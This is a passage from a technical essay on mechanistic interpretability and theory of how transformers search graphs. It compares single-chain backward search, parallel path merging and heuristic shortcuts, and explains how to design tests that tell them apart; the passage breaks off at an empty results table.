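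The high accuracy also depends on the trees, which have only 16 nodes. Long paths in them have few forks, and a handful of stored chains can cover much of the distance. In larger trees with long side branches, the heuristic would settle fewer choices and the stored chains would have to cover longer distances, so accuracy might well drop at some length. Brinkmann and colleagues did not test this. Such a drop would mark the length at which merging and the heuristic are no longer enough, and anyone who mistook it for the depth bound would overestimate how many edges the model climbs per layer.

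It is also unclear how much merging and the heuristic each contribute. One way to find out would be to disable the register tokens and plot accuracy against path length. If the heuristic contributes little, accuracy should fall towards chance just beyond five edges.

### One small model and later work

The circuit comes from a single small network. Brinkmann and colleagues cite research in which small changes to the training settings or the initial weights led networks to learn quite different algorithms. Another training run might therefore have produced a different circuit, perhaps with the same accuracy.

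Some features of the set-up make a clean backward chain more likely. Each node has different tokens for the start and the end of an edge, so the attention heads do not have to compute which role it plays. The model was also trained on only one task, so nearly all its layers could be used for climbing the tree. A language model uses its layers for many other things, so fewer may be available for any one procedure. Brinkmann and colleagues leave open whether large language models solve such tasks in a similar way.

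Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on shuffled edge lists but restricted their detailed analysis to lists in backward order, which begin with the leaves and end with the root. In these lists, the edge above a node always comes after the edges below it. The order affects which positions are useful, because a register token can climb only through edges that come before its own position. Preliminary observations of other orders suggested similar mechanisms with different register tokens. The example tree is consistent with this. Its list is not in backward order, since one of the root's edges comes third, but they still found backward chains at both the last position and register tokens.

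Later papers have built on the result. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents deduction heads as a case of multi-step reasoning within a single forward pass. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* uses the circuit to motivate its theory of path-finding. These citations and extensions do not by themselves replicate the result.

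A closer comparison is *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), which searches for circuits in two five-layer transformers trained on a two-step version of the pattern completion that induction heads perform. The search removes parts of the network one after another and keeps those that matter for accuracy. The parts it kept included the expected chain of a head that copies the previous token, two successive matching heads and a readout. They also included a few units, three of them in the first model, that raised accuracy but are not part of any standard account of induction.

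These units are smaller than heads, so a search that treats each head as indivisible would miss them. Brinkmann and colleagues worked largely at the level of heads. In their model, the same heads in layers 5 and 6 contribute to both merging and the leaf heuristic, so the analysis could have missed such units.

Xu and colleagues found attention moving backward on star graphs, which gives some independent support for the climbing, but the arms their models solved were too short to test the depth bound.

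## How parallel merging reaches beyond one step per layer

The tree-search model merges stored chains only in its last two layers. If a transformer merged chains at every node in every layer, its reach would double with each added layer, so six layers would cover 32 edges instead of five. Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers that appear to search this way.

### Joining stored sets

In the path-merging algorithm, each node has a token position that holds a set of nodes. Suppose this set contains the node itself and nodes that lead to it. Layer 1 joins the two ends of every edge, so each set goes back one edge. In each later layer, every position finds the farthest node in its set and adds that node's set to its own. If both sets go back r edges, the combined set goes back 2r, so after layer ℓ the sets go back up to 2^(ℓ−1) edges.

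For example, take the eight-edge path A→B→C→D→E→F→G→H→I, where A is the current node and I is the goal:

| Layer | Single chain: node written | Merging: set at I's position | Merging: set at E's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | H to I | D to E |
| 2 | H | G to I | C to E |
| 3 | G | E to I | A to E |
| 4 | F | A to I | A to E |
| 5 | E | | |
| 6 | D | | |
| 7 | C | | |
| 8 | B | | |
| 9 | A | | |

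Merging finishes in layer 4, when the goal's position reads from E's position. E's set already goes back to A by then, so this one read adds four edges. By layer 4, the single chain has only reached F. It writes B, the right answer, in layer 8 and reaches A in layer 9. For a path of d edges, a single chain needs d+1 layers on the stricter count, while merging needs ⌈log₂ d⌉+1. For 20 edges, the single chain needs 21 layers and merging needs six.

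The model still has to output the next node, which is the child of A that appears in the goal's set. That set contains B but none of A's other children, unless they also lead to the goal. If this information has to move to another position first, that may take one more layer.

Each position could equally well hold the nodes that its own node leads to, and the right child would be the one whose set contains the goal. The doubling is the same in both versions. Most merges also happen in the middle of the graph, before the sets connect to the start or the goal. The distinction between forward and backward chaining therefore matters less here than for a single chain.

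Merging takes fewer layers but does far more work, since every position builds its set whether or not its node lies on the path.

### A six-layer model that searches 20 steps

Saparov and colleagues used the GPT-2 design with six layers and one attention head per layer. They removed the causal mask so that every position could attend to every other, which makes merging much easier when the edges come in random order. The input had room for 128 tokens and graphs of up to 41 nodes. The models trained on 883 million examples, drawn fresh during training, and the experimenters removed any that also appeared in the test set.

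They compared three ways of generating the graphs. In the naïve distribution, the nodes are in a fixed order, and each node's parents are drawn at random from the earlier nodes. A node has one parent with probability 5/8, and two, three or four with probability 1/8 each. In the star distribution, the number of arms and their length are sampled uniformly.

For each training example in the balanced distribution, the generator chooses a lookahead so that lookaheads are uniformly distributed over the examples. It lays a chain of that many edges from the start to the goal, then attaches other branches to the start that are equally long or one edge longer. With only these branches, the start would be identifiable as the only node without a parent, so the generator adds a chain that leads into it, along with extra nodes that have up to three parents and three children each. Finally, it shuffles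 the node names.

The training distribution made a large difference:

| Training graphs | Result on held-out graphs |
|---|---|
| Naïve | Low accuracy at larger lookaheads, including some that occurred in training, such as 5 |
| Star | Reasonable on balanced graphs, worse on naïve ones |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 20 | Near-perfect on all three kinds |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | Also solved 13 and 14, but nothing longer |

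The third model's accuracy rules out the single-chain explanation. A lookahead of 20 requires the right path and the wrong branch to have at least 20 edges each. Together with the start, these use up all 41 nodes, so the graph is a star with two equal arms, and a guess is right half the time. A single backward chain in six layers would stop five edges above the goal, 14 edges below the node the model has to name. Even two chains, one from each end, would leave a gap of about ten edges. A model limited to either method would score about 50%, but this one was almost always right.

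Local shortcuts help little in a star graph, so the model must have joined stretches of path that several positions had computed in parallel. This doesn't show that it reasoned backward, because it could also have solved the task using sets that point forward, towards the goal.

The fourth model also has six layers, but it fails at a lookahead of 15. Depth can't be the reason, since the third model solved 20. But someone who saw only the fourth model's accuracy curve could easily attribute the failure to depth. Five layers of full doubling reach 16 edges, so a failure at 15 might suggest a merging algorithm that uses one layer for something else. A single chain that covered three edges per layer would also fail at about the same lookahead.

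### What the computation graphs contain

To find out how the models search, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed a computation graph for each of 2,000 inputs, 100 for each lookahead. They did not have to assume a particular algorithm to build these graphs, which they did in five steps:

1. They ran the model on the input and recorded its activations, attention weights and prediction.
2. In the last layer, they set each attention weight at the final token first to zero and then to a large value. If the score of the predicted node fell by more than a threshold, they marked the weight as important.
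3. They did the same in the earlier layers, and also marked weights that changed the important attention in the last layer.
4. For each important weight, they replaced one node name in the input or blanked out one position. If this changed the match between the two tokens, the attention head was using that piece of information.
5. Starting from layer 1, they kept an attention operation only if the information it used had demonstrably reached both tokens, and discarded any operation that did not lead to the output.

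They then looked for merges in the graphs and counted an input as explained by path merging if an unbroken series of merges carried every node on the correct path from its own token in the first layer to the final token in the last layer. Almost all inputs to the trained models met this criterion. The method did not detect the algorithm in an untrained control model with random weights.

A single missing node is enough to fail the criterion, but a merge can meet it by adding a set that spans only one edge. A single chain is a series of such merges. The graphs and the success at 20 steps together distinguish the two algorithms, because six layers can cover that distance only if some merges join long stretches. Saparov and colleagues also allow that the model may use other algorithms or heuristics alongside merging on some examples.

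A merge is maximal if it joins the largest sets available at that layer. Suppose node 1 has the set {1, 2} and node 2 has {2, 3}. A maximal merge gives node 1 the set {1, 2, 3}. A merge that used only {2} from node 2's set would add nothing, because node 1's set already contains 2. The share of maximal merges was clearly below 100%, so the trained models did not double their reach in every layer.

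The models did not need to double the span at every layer. Full doubling in six layers reaches 32 edges, but the longest lookahead that fits into the input is 20, so sets that span 1, 2, 4, 7, 12 and 20 edges after successive layers would be enough. For the model trained on lookaheads up to 12, spans of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 would be enough, and an algorithm with those spans would fail at lookaheads not far above 12. Saparov and colleagues give a similar explanation for why that model did not fully generalise.

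The method is practical only for small models. The number of forward passes grows with the number of layers, the square of the input length, the number of inputs and the number of features that the experimenter changes. With six layers and 128 tokens, each input has about 98,000 attention weights to test, before counting the features.

### Why doubling needs only logarithmic depth

Theorists had already shown that transformers could use parallel merging to cover more than one step per layer. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky studied the k-hop induction heads task. The model must repeat an ordinary induction head's lookup k times, starting each lookup where the previous one ended.

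Their example is the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a. The last letter is a. The previous a is the sixth letter and b follows it, so the one-hop answer is b. The b before that is the fourth letter and c follows it, so the two-hop answer is c. No earlier c exists, so the search ends there.

Sanford and colleagues prove that ⌊log₂ k⌋+2 layers are enough for k hops, even though each hop depends on the one before. Their construction needs only a single head per layer, and its vectors don't have to grow with k. Layer 1 copies the previous letter into each position, and layer 2 makes the first hop, so every position then holds its own one-hop result. In layer 3, each position reads the one-hop result stored two hops back, which gives it the three-hop result. In layer 4, it reads the three-hop result stored four hops back, which gives it the seven-hop result. An L-layer model can therefore handle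 2^(L−1)−1 hops, or 31 with six layers.

This construction works with a causal mask because each hop leads to an earlier position in the sequence. It also requires less storage than merging in a general graph, because each position has only one place to go next and can store a pointer instead of a set. The same is true of backward search in a tree, where every node has one parent.

They also argue that no algorithm could do much better than logarithmic depth. Their proof relies on an unproven but widely accepted conjecture that the number of rounds a parallel computer needs to tell one large cycle from two cycles of half the size grows with the logarithm of the size. If the conjecture holds, a transformer that is not too wide needs a number of layers at least proportional to log k. In their experiments, doubling the number of heads and the vector width helped about as much as adding one layer.

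Sanford and colleagues then trained models with two to six layers on 100-token sequences made from four letters, with 0 to 16 hops. The two-layer model solved only one hop, and each added layer roughly doubled the limit, to 2, 4, 8 and 16 hops. The six-layer model's limit may be higher, because they tested no more than 16 hops. The limits of 2, 4 and 8 hops are below the 3, 7 and 15 that the construction allows at those depths.

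Attention maps suggest that the models learned something close to the construction. In the six-layer model, on one 16-hop example, the first layer read the previous letter and the second made one hop. The next four layers read from about 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops back, whereas the construction would have read from 2, 4, 8 and 16. Like the models that Saparov and colleagues trained on graphs, this one made larger jumps in successive layers but did not make each jump as large as possible.

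### Graphs, next steps and the causal mask

Graph connectivity is harder than the k-hop task, because a node can have several edges to follow. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, construct a transformer that decides whether a path leads from one node to another. Let B_ℓ(i, j) mean that a path of at most 2^ℓ edges leads from i to j. The model repeatedly applies the rule

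B_(ℓ+1)(i, j) is true if, for some node k, both B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j) are true

Any path from i to j of up to twice the current length must have a midpoint k within the current length of both ends. The model tests all possible midpoints at once, using one extra token for every combination of i, k and j. Each doubling takes two layers, one to check the combinations and another to collect the results.

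For a graph with n nodes, the construction needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers. A 32-layer model can handle graphs with 128 nodes, and so paths of up to 127 edges, but it also needs about 2.1 million extra tokens. The result guarantees nothing for models with fewer than 18 layers. Such models may still be able to search, because the construction has to work for every graph and uses most of its first layers to calculate which nodes each token stands for.

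The earlier formula for reach, with s layers for set-up and g layers for each step, carries over to merging if the result moves into the exponent:

reach = 2^⌊(L − s) / g⌋

Here g is the number of layers per doubling. In the simplest version, s and g are both 1, while the connectivity construction has s = 18 and g = 2.

A trained model may need a larger g. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with six to 24 layers to track a series of permutations of five objects, another task that a model can solve by combining neighbouring stretches. Doubling the longest sequence that a model could handle with at least 95% accuracy took about 4.8 more layers, slightly more than the four in the corresponding construction. Without this estimate, the modest gain from each added layer could easily be mistaken for evidence that the model was not merging.

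Ma and Sojoudi (2026) show in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a transformer with L ≥ 3 layers can look ahead 1+2^(L−3) edges when choosing the next node. The first layer builds a record of each edge and copies in the goal. The second collects each node's direct neighbours, each of the next L−3 layers doubles the range, and the last picks a child from which the goal is within range. With six layers, three doublings take the range from one edge to eight, and the edge from the current node to its child makes nine.

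If none of the children leads to the goal within this range, the model falls back on depth-first search. It moves to the first unvisited child and backtracks at dead ends. On a test that scores only the first move, its accuracy would drop sharply to the level of guessing beyond nine edges. A test that lets the model keep writing would show no such depth limit, because the model still finds the goal.

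Most language models use a causal mask, but both constructions leave it out of at least some heads. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) prove in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* that the mask can prevent merging. Their task is to apply L functions in sequence, where most steps also need a value that appears only at the end of the prompt. Earlier positions can't attend to these values, so they can't compute in advance where two successive steps lead. With the mask, a small model with L layers fails on long enough prompts, while L+1 layers are enough. Without it, a number of layers proportional to log L is enough.

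In path-finding, the graph's edges don't change with the goal, so masked positions can still build up chains before the goal appears, as the register tokens in the tree-search model do. The order of the edges may affect how far the chains get. Chen and colleagues' proof doesn't predict where a real model would fail. For six layers, even with a prompt of a million tokens, it covers only models narrower than any practical transformer.

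### What a model can express and what it learns

Each of these constructions shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the gap between the two can be. In its task, the model has to apply k permutations given in the prompt, alternating with k hidden ones that it must learn in training. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can do this by doubling, but it needs wide vectors. For 32 steps over 41 items, the construction uses 10,496 numbers per position.

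They prove that learning the task from examples with exactly k steps takes data or computation that grows exponentially with k. The proof covers a broad class of methods that learn from statistical averages, which serves as a model of gradient descent. If the training data also includes shorter problems, the requirement grows only polynomially, whether the short problems come first or all lengths are mixed together. Depth is the same in both cases, so a model could have enough layers for 32 steps and still fail to learn the task from 32-step examples alone.

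This bound does not apply directly to path-finding, where the prompt contains all the edges and the model has no hidden permutations to learn. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* notes that such proofs also typically concern the hardest function in a class, which may not be the one an experimenter cares about. But the successful models in both experiments described above did train on a mixture of lengths. Sanford and colleagues used 0 to 16 hops, and Saparov and colleagues varied the lookahead uniformly.

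Saparov and colleagues found that even with balanced data, fewer models learned the task as the graphs grew, until almost none did. They trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each graph size, with 236 million examples per model. Eight layers of full doubling reach 128 edges, so a shortage of layers is unlikely to be the cause. Larger models did not reliably learn from fewer examples, and models with a causal mask had similar trouble.

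They also let models write out a depth-first search one node at a time. Three layers were then enough for all the graph sizes they tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Since each output required only a short computation, this difficulty can't come from a limit on how many steps fit into one forward pass.

### Where each algorithm stops

The algorithms have the following reach in a single forward pass:

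| Algorithm | Reach with L layers | L = 3 | L = 6 | L = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain, one edge per layer | L−1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Path merging with full doubling | 2^(L−1) | 4 | 32 | 128 |
| k-hop construction of Sanford and colleagues | 2^(L−1)−1 | 3 | 31 | 127 |
| Look-ahead search of Ma and Sojoudi | 1+2^(L−3) | 2 | 9 | 33 |
| Connectivity construction of Merrill and Sabharwal | graphs of 2^⌊(L−18)/2⌋ nodes | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |

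Transformers may be able to reach further than the doubling algorithms do. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove a reach of 3^L for a simplified transformer.

Every algorithm in the table fails at some path length. This probably also holds for algorithms nobody has thought of yet, because under standard conjectures in complexity theory no transformer of fixed depth can decide connectivity in graphs of every size. A model's failure on long enough paths is therefore not evidence for any particular algorithm. Only the length at which it fails can be informative, and in shallow models even that length does little to distinguish the algorithms. With three layers, the first four algorithms in the table can handle paths of at most two to four edges, so counting one edge more or less could make one algorithm look like another.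 With eight layers, a single chain can handle at most seven edges, while full doubling can handle 128.

If a six-layer model reliably solves paths of 20 edges on graphs without useful shortcuts, it cannot be relying on a single chain. But a six-layer model that fails at six edges may still be merging, because it may not have learned to search as far as its layers allow, like the model that only learned lookaheads up to 12.

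## Heuristic shortcuts that hide or imitate a depth limit

Single chains and merging algorithms both follow the path, so both fail once it is too long for the model's layers. A heuristic shortcut relies on a feature that often accompanies the right answer, such as how many edges a node has, instead of following the path. It may therefore need only a layer or two, however far away the goal is.

A shortcut can hide a real depth limit by keeping accuracy up on longer paths. The tree-search model's preference for child nodes that have children of their own may do this. A shortcut that works less well on long paths can also imitate a depth limit in a model that never chains.

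Suppose a rule picks the right branch at 75% of forks, and the test trees have one fork for every two edges. The rule then finds the whole path in 75% of cases at two edges, 56% at four, 42% at six and 32% at eight. If the model has six layers, an experimenter might mistake the drop below 50% at six edges for a five-edge limit on backward chaining, although the number of layers did not cause the drop. If only the choice at the first fork were scored, the same model would get 75% at every path length.

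### A reach that triples with each layer

Ye and colleagues studied both a depth limit and a shortcut in the same kind of model. In their connectivity task, the model has to decide for every pair of nodes in an undirected graph whether a path joins them. Each node has one token that lists its neighbours, so the model does not have to assemble the edges first. The model has no causal mask.

The proofs of the main results assume a simplified transformer that has only attention layers and appends each layer's output to the vector instead of adding it. In the construction, each position holds a set of nodes and reads from every position whose set shares a node with its own. If each set covers everything within r edges, the sets of two nodes up to 2r edges apart can overlap. The farther node's set extends another r edges, so the new reach is 3r. The reach starts at one edge and grows to 3 after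 one layer, 9 after two and 27 after three. Path merging only doubles the reach at each layer because each position reads from a node inside its own set.

The theorem uses a graph's diameter, here the greatest distance between any two connected nodes. With suitable weights, an L-layer model of this kind is right about every pair of nodes in every graph with a diameter of up to 3^L. Ye and colleagues call this limit the model's capacity. They also prove that a model with only non-negative weights cannot exceed it, because any such model makes a mistake on some graph with a diameter of 3^L+1, provided the graph may have enough nodes (23 are enough for two layers).

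The proof assumes non-negative weights because a model with such weights can add evidence that two nodes are connected but can never remove it. If an early layer wrongly links two separate parts of a graph, the error survives to the output. When no layer makes such an error, the distance information can travel at most triples with each layer. Negative weights might cancel false links, so the proof does not rule out a longer reach for models that have them.

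The limit also held in experiments without the assumption. Ye and colleagues trained a two-layer model on random graphs with 24 nodes and a three-layer model on graphs with 64 nodes, without restricting the sign of the weights. On new graphs, the two-layer model was at least 99% accurate for nodes up to 9 edges apart, and the three-layer model for nodes up to 27 edges apart. Neither was reliable beyond that. A standard two-layer transformer was also reliable only up to 9 edges.

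These results are strong evidence of a depth limit because the failures occurred at exactly the lengths the theory predicts, and at two different depths. But they do not support the idea that a model takes one step per layer, which would let a two-layer model follow only two or three edges. Accuracy by distance also leaves out unconnected pairs, which have no distance, so a model that called every pair connected would score 100% at every distance.

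### Failure on paths within capacity

Ye and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers on a billion random 20-node graphs, in which each possible edge had an 8% chance of being present. The models got every pair of nodes right on almost all new graphs of the same kind. But they got almost no graphs completely right when each graph consisted of two separate ten-node chains, even though connected nodes in these graphs are at most 9 edges apart, which is within the capacity of two layers.

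They also failed on two separate ten-node cliques. Every node in a clique has an edge to every other, so path length cannot be the problem. Neither adding layers nor searching extensively over training settings helped.

The score on the chains does not show which pairs the models got wrong. Two ten-node chains contain 90 connected pairs and 100 unconnected ones, and one mistake of either kind makes the whole graph count as a failure. If the experimenters had tested only the chains, they might have concluded that two layers are too few for nine edges.

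Ye and colleagues trace the failure to a shortcut based on degree, the number of edges a node has. They show that if the weights are non-negative and each layer treats all node names alike, the weights of each layer split into two parts:

- The algorithmic channel compares nodes by identity. It lets a position read from another only if their sets share a node, and so carries out the search described above.
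- The heuristic channel ignores identity and only adds up how many connections each node has. In the simplest case, it gives a pair of nodes a score that grows with the product of their degrees.

The degree heuristic gives a high score to a node with five edges and a node with four, whether or not a path joins them. This is often right in a random graph, because well-connected nodes tend to belong to the same large component. It fails on two chains because the fourth and sixth nodes of one chain and the sixth node of the other all have two edges, so degree alone gives the same answer for a connected pair and an unconnected pair. In the cliques, every node has nine edges, so the heuristic links nodes that have no path between them.

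### How long paths train the shortcut

Whether the shortcut survives training depends on the graphs in the data. Ye and colleagues derive how the training loss responds to a stronger heuristic channel. Up to a constant, the change in loss is the average over graphs of

Σ D over unconnected pairs − Σ D × (1 − φ)/φ over connected pairs

Here D is how much the stronger channel would raise a pair's score, and φ is the probability the model already assigns to the pair being connected. If the result is positive, the heuristic increases the loss and training weakens it, while a negative result means training strengthens it.

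The factor (1 − φ)/φ gives great weight to connected pairs that the model misses. It is about 0.01 when φ is 0.99 but 19 when φ is 0.05, so one missed connection can offset 19 unconnected pairs with the same D. The search raises φ towards 1 for pairs within capacity, so they soon stop supporting the heuristic. It contributes nothing for pairs beyond capacity, so their φ stays low unless the heuristic raises it. Connected graphs whose diameter exceeds capacity therefore train the model to use the heuristic.

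Early in training, φ is low for almost every connected pair, and both channels grow. In a one-layer model trained on eight-node graphs, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps. The heuristic channel then shrank but did not disappear.

The remedy is to remove graphs that exceed the model's capacity from the training data. When Ye and colleagues did this for the one-layer model, the algorithmic channel accounted for nearly all of the weights. They then trained the standard two-layer transformer only on graphs of diameter 9 or less, and it generalised to the two chains and improved on the two cliques. The number of layers had not changed, so the earlier failure on chains was not caused by a depth limit.

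A small share of training graphs beyond the model's capacity did no harm, so the remedy does not need perfectly clean data, but removing graphs within capacity hurts performance. A one-layer model has a capacity of 3. When its training graphs had diameters of at most 2, it solved the smaller of two sizes of test chain but not the larger. With diameters of up to 4, it did poorly on both. It did best when the training diameters went up to exactly 3.

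This is a problem for depth tests, because their training data often includes paths longer than the suspected limit. In Brinkmann and colleagues' trees, for instance, nearly half of the goals are too far away for a single chain to reach. Ye and colleagues do not show that the theory carries over from connectivity to path-finding, but if it does, such data would encourage the shortcuts that make the limit hard to see.

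### Reading the answer from the prefix

Models can also learn a shortcut from the answer itself. In ordinary next-token training, known as teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of the answer with the correct earlier tokens in its input. On a star graph, it can then copy every node after the first from the edge list without searching. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) called this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

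The test for the cheat was to give trained models a random neighbour of the centre as the first node of the answer. The models almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal, except on graphs with many arms, where training was difficult. When the models had to choose the first node themselves, they only guessed. A pretrained GPT-2 with 36 layers also guessed on arms of four edges, although a backward chain of that length needs far fewer layers.

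The cheat can make a model that cannot search look better on longer paths. This can happen when an experimenter scores each move separately and supplies the correct path so far. On a graph with five arms of four edges, the model guesses the first node and gets the other three right, for an average accuracy of 80% per move. With arms of ten edges, the average rises to 92%. Accuracy over the whole path is 20% in both cases.

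Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained models without the cheat by replacing the answer tokens in the input with a meaningless placeholder. Most of these models could not fit even the training data, and Frydenlund also notes that the method does not work consistently. But on some of the easier graphs, the models learned the whole task, including the first node. In one GPT-2 model, accuracy rose first for the nodes closest to the goal. This order would be expected if the model learned to search backward one step at a time, but it does not prove that the model did so.

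### Geometry instead of search

If every example uses the same graph, the model can take a different shortcut by storing the graph in its weights, and it may arrange the nodes' vectors so that it no longer has to search. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* demonstrates this on star graphs with up to 50,000 nodes. The prompt contains only the node at the tip of an arm, and the model has to name the arm's first node. Training covered every edge of the graph but gave the first node for only 75% of the arms. The models reached up to 100% accuracy on the remaining arms and succeeded on paths of six to ten edges.

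The vectors of the nodes at the two ends of an arm had moved closer together than those of nodes on different arms. Suppose the tip of an arm has the vector (0.9, 0.1), and two neighbours of the centre have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The dot products of the tip's vector with these two are 0.9 and 0.1, so the first neighbour is on the same arm as the tip. Finding it takes a single comparison, whether the arm has three edges or ten. If the weights held only a list of edges, the model would have to look up one predecessor after another.

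The same geometry appeared in models trained only on single edges, with no path-finding examples. When the researchers froze the vectors so they could not rearrange, models failed at the task. This suggests that success depends on the geometry, and a method like this has no depth bound.

*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025) compares graphs that should suit such a geometry with graphs that should not. Roy and Saparov trained four-layer transformers, each on a single directed graph. Given a pair of nodes, the model has to output whether a path leads from the first to the second. The training data contains the answers for most pairs, and the test uses held-out pairs.

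In a grid graph, every node has coordinates, and each edge increases one coordinate by 1. A path exists exactly when no coordinate has to decrease. For example, a path leads from (2, 3) to (5, 7), but none leads from (2, 3) to (5, 1). A model that has learned the coordinates can answer by subtraction, without tracing the path.

Accuracy was nearly perfect on a two-dimensional grid with 100 nodes, but about 80% on ten separate chains with 100 nodes in total. Wider vectors did not improve accuracy on the chains. Roy and Saparov suggest that separate chains have no simple low-dimensional geometry. They infer this from the accuracy and did not examine the models' vectors.

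Their explanation can't be quite right, because two coordinates are enough for any number of separate chains. For example, with the chains A→B→C and D→E→F, we can put A, B and C at (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6), and D, E and F at (4, 1), (5, 2) and (6, 3). Moving forward along a chain increases both coordinates, while moving from one chain to the other always decreases one of them, so the grid's subtraction rule works here too. Since a suitable geometry exists for the chains, the difference must lie in how easily the model learns it during training.

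Results on larger graphs fit this interpretation. With ten chains, accuracy was about 60% for 50 nodes and 80% for 100, but close to 100% for 200 nodes or more. At 800 nodes, each chain has 80 nodes, so distances go up to 79 edges. In four layers, following a single chain covers three edges, and path merging with full doubling covers eight. A depth limit should make accuracy fall as paths grow longer, but it rose. Roy and Saparov attribute the improvement to the larger number of connected pairs in the training data.

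A stored geometry of this kind can affect the results when a test asks a language model about facts from its training data, but not when it uses path-finding prompts with fresh random node names. If the model correctly answers a many-step question about those facts, it may have compared two vectors instead of chaining. If it fails, the cause may be the geometry rather than the number of layers.

### Could the shortcut be a fallback?

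A defender of backward chaining might reply that we should expect a model with a depth limit to learn shortcuts. Such a model cannot reduce its loss on long paths by searching further, so training will teach it a rule that at least improves its guesses. The formula of Ye and colleagues supports this, since the heuristic persists because of the pairs beyond the model's capacity. Finding a shortcut therefore does not show that a model never chains.

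The reply is reasonable, but it also makes the chaining hypothesis compatible with almost any accuracy on long paths. To test it, an experimenter needs cases in which a chainer with a fallback and a model with only the shortcut give different answers:

| Branch the shortcut favours | Chainer with a fallback, goal within reach | Chainer with a fallback, goal beyond reach | Shortcut only, any distance |
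|---|---|---|---|
| Right one | right | right | right |
| Wrong one | right | wrong | wrong |
| None | right | guesses | guesses |

The two models differ only when the goal is within reach and the shortcut does not favour the right branch. An experimenter therefore can't tell them apart using long paths or ordinary random graphs on which the shortcut usually works. The experimenter also needs an independent estimate of the reach.

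The results on chains and cliques count against the simplest version of the reply. If the models had used the degree rule only for distant nodes, they should have solved the cliques, where all connected nodes are neighbours. In these models, search and the shortcut contribute to the same score, so the shortcut can also cause errors on problems that search could solve. When the shortcut favours the wrong branch, a wrong answer may therefore mean either that the model has no search or that the shortcut outweighs it. Graphs on which the shortcut favours no branch avoid this ambiguity.

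If the reply is right, adding layers should also extend the range over which the model avoids the shortcut, and training only on paths within reach should weaken the shortcut. Ye and colleagues confirmed the second prediction for the degree rule.

### Building graphs on which shortcuts fail

An experimenter can make shortcuts useless by building branches that differ only in whether they lead to the goal. Star graphs with arms of equal length do this, as do trees in which all branches at a fork have the same shape. The goal should then appear in every possible position equally often, so that a rule that ignores the goal scores exactly at chance.

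Some shortcuts use the goal, such as choosing the arm whose edges are closest to the goal's edge in the list. Shuffling the edges and drawing new node names for every prompt removes these clues. To exclude the prefix cheat, the experimenter should also score only the first node, with no part of the answer in the input.

A stricter test uses pairs of graphs that differ in only two edges. Suppose that two arms leave the centre S:

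S→a→b→c→d and S→p→q→r→s

If the goal is d, the right first node is a. Now replace b→c and q→r with b→r and q→c, keeping the new edges at the same places in the list. The arms become

S→a→b→r→s and S→p→q→c→d

The goal is still d, but the right first node is now p. Every node has as many edges as before, both arms have the same length, and the edges next to the centre and the goal have not changed. A rule that uses only these features gives the same answer for both graphs, so it gets at least one of them wrong. To solve both, the model has to use the edges in the middle.

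The same exchange works for connectivity. If the two chains have no common centre, swapping the edges changes whether a path leads from a to d but leaves all degrees the same. For directed graphs, it also helps to ask about each connected pair in reverse, as Roy and Saparov did. A rule that ignores the order of the two nodes gives the same answer for both directions, so one answer is wrong.

The experimenter should then run the known shortcuts on the finished test set. With four arms and 1,000 independently drawn graphs, chance accuracy is 25% with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, so a rule that scores 30% is exploiting a clue in the graphs. To catch unknown shortcuts, the experimenter can also train a one-layer model on graphs of the same kind. Even with tripling, one layer reaches only three edges, so if the model beats chance on longer arms, the graphs still contain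 a clue.

A model may also fail on such graphs because they differ from its training data. The test should include short arms, which a chaining model ought to solve, and the training data should include similar graphs, as the balanced distribution of Saparov and colleagues does. If the model then succeeds on short arms but does no better than chance on long ones, a shortcut is unlikely to explain the result. The model may still have failed to learn the longer search, as happened when Xu and colleagues trained models on star graphs.

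## Why failure on longer paths may come from training

Suppose a model has no shortcut available, and it solves star graphs with short arms but only guesses on long ones. It may have too few layers for the longer chain. It may have enough layers, but training didn't produce weights that use them to follow the whole chain. Or training may have produced a procedure that works, but fails on paths longer than those in the training data.

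Accuracy can fall at the same length in all three cases, but training affects each failure differently. A model with too few layers fails at that length however it is trained. If the model didn't learn the procedure in training, the same architecture may succeed with different examples or a different loss. If the learned procedure doesn't extend to longer paths, the model fails only at lengths it never trained on, which seems to be why the merging model trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed at 15.

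### Training on one length at a time

Xu and colleagues wanted to know which searches a model would learn without help. In each training run, all graphs had the same number of arms and the same arm length, so the model couldn't learn the search on three-edge arms and then extend it to four. It had to output only the first node on the way to the goal, so it got no credit if it traced the arm back correctly but stopped one node early.

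The researchers began with arms of three edges and trained five copies of each model, one each on graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 arms. If at least one copy beat chance, they repeated the training from the original weights with arms one edge longer. A model's discovery ceiling is the longest arm length at which at least one copy beat chance.

To beat chance, a model had to get so many of the N test graphs right that a guesser would do as well with a probability of at most 10⁻⁵:

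P(X ≥ n) ≤ 10⁻⁵, where X is the number of correct guesses out of N, each with probability 1/k

With two arms and 2,048 test graphs, passing the threshold takes an accuracy of about 55%. With 100 test graphs, the number used for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, it takes 72 correct answers for two arms and 26 for ten. A model is very unlikely to pass by luck, but passing doesn't mean it has mastered the task.

### Where training stopped

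| Model | Training graphs per run | Longest arms learned | Numbers of arms solved at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
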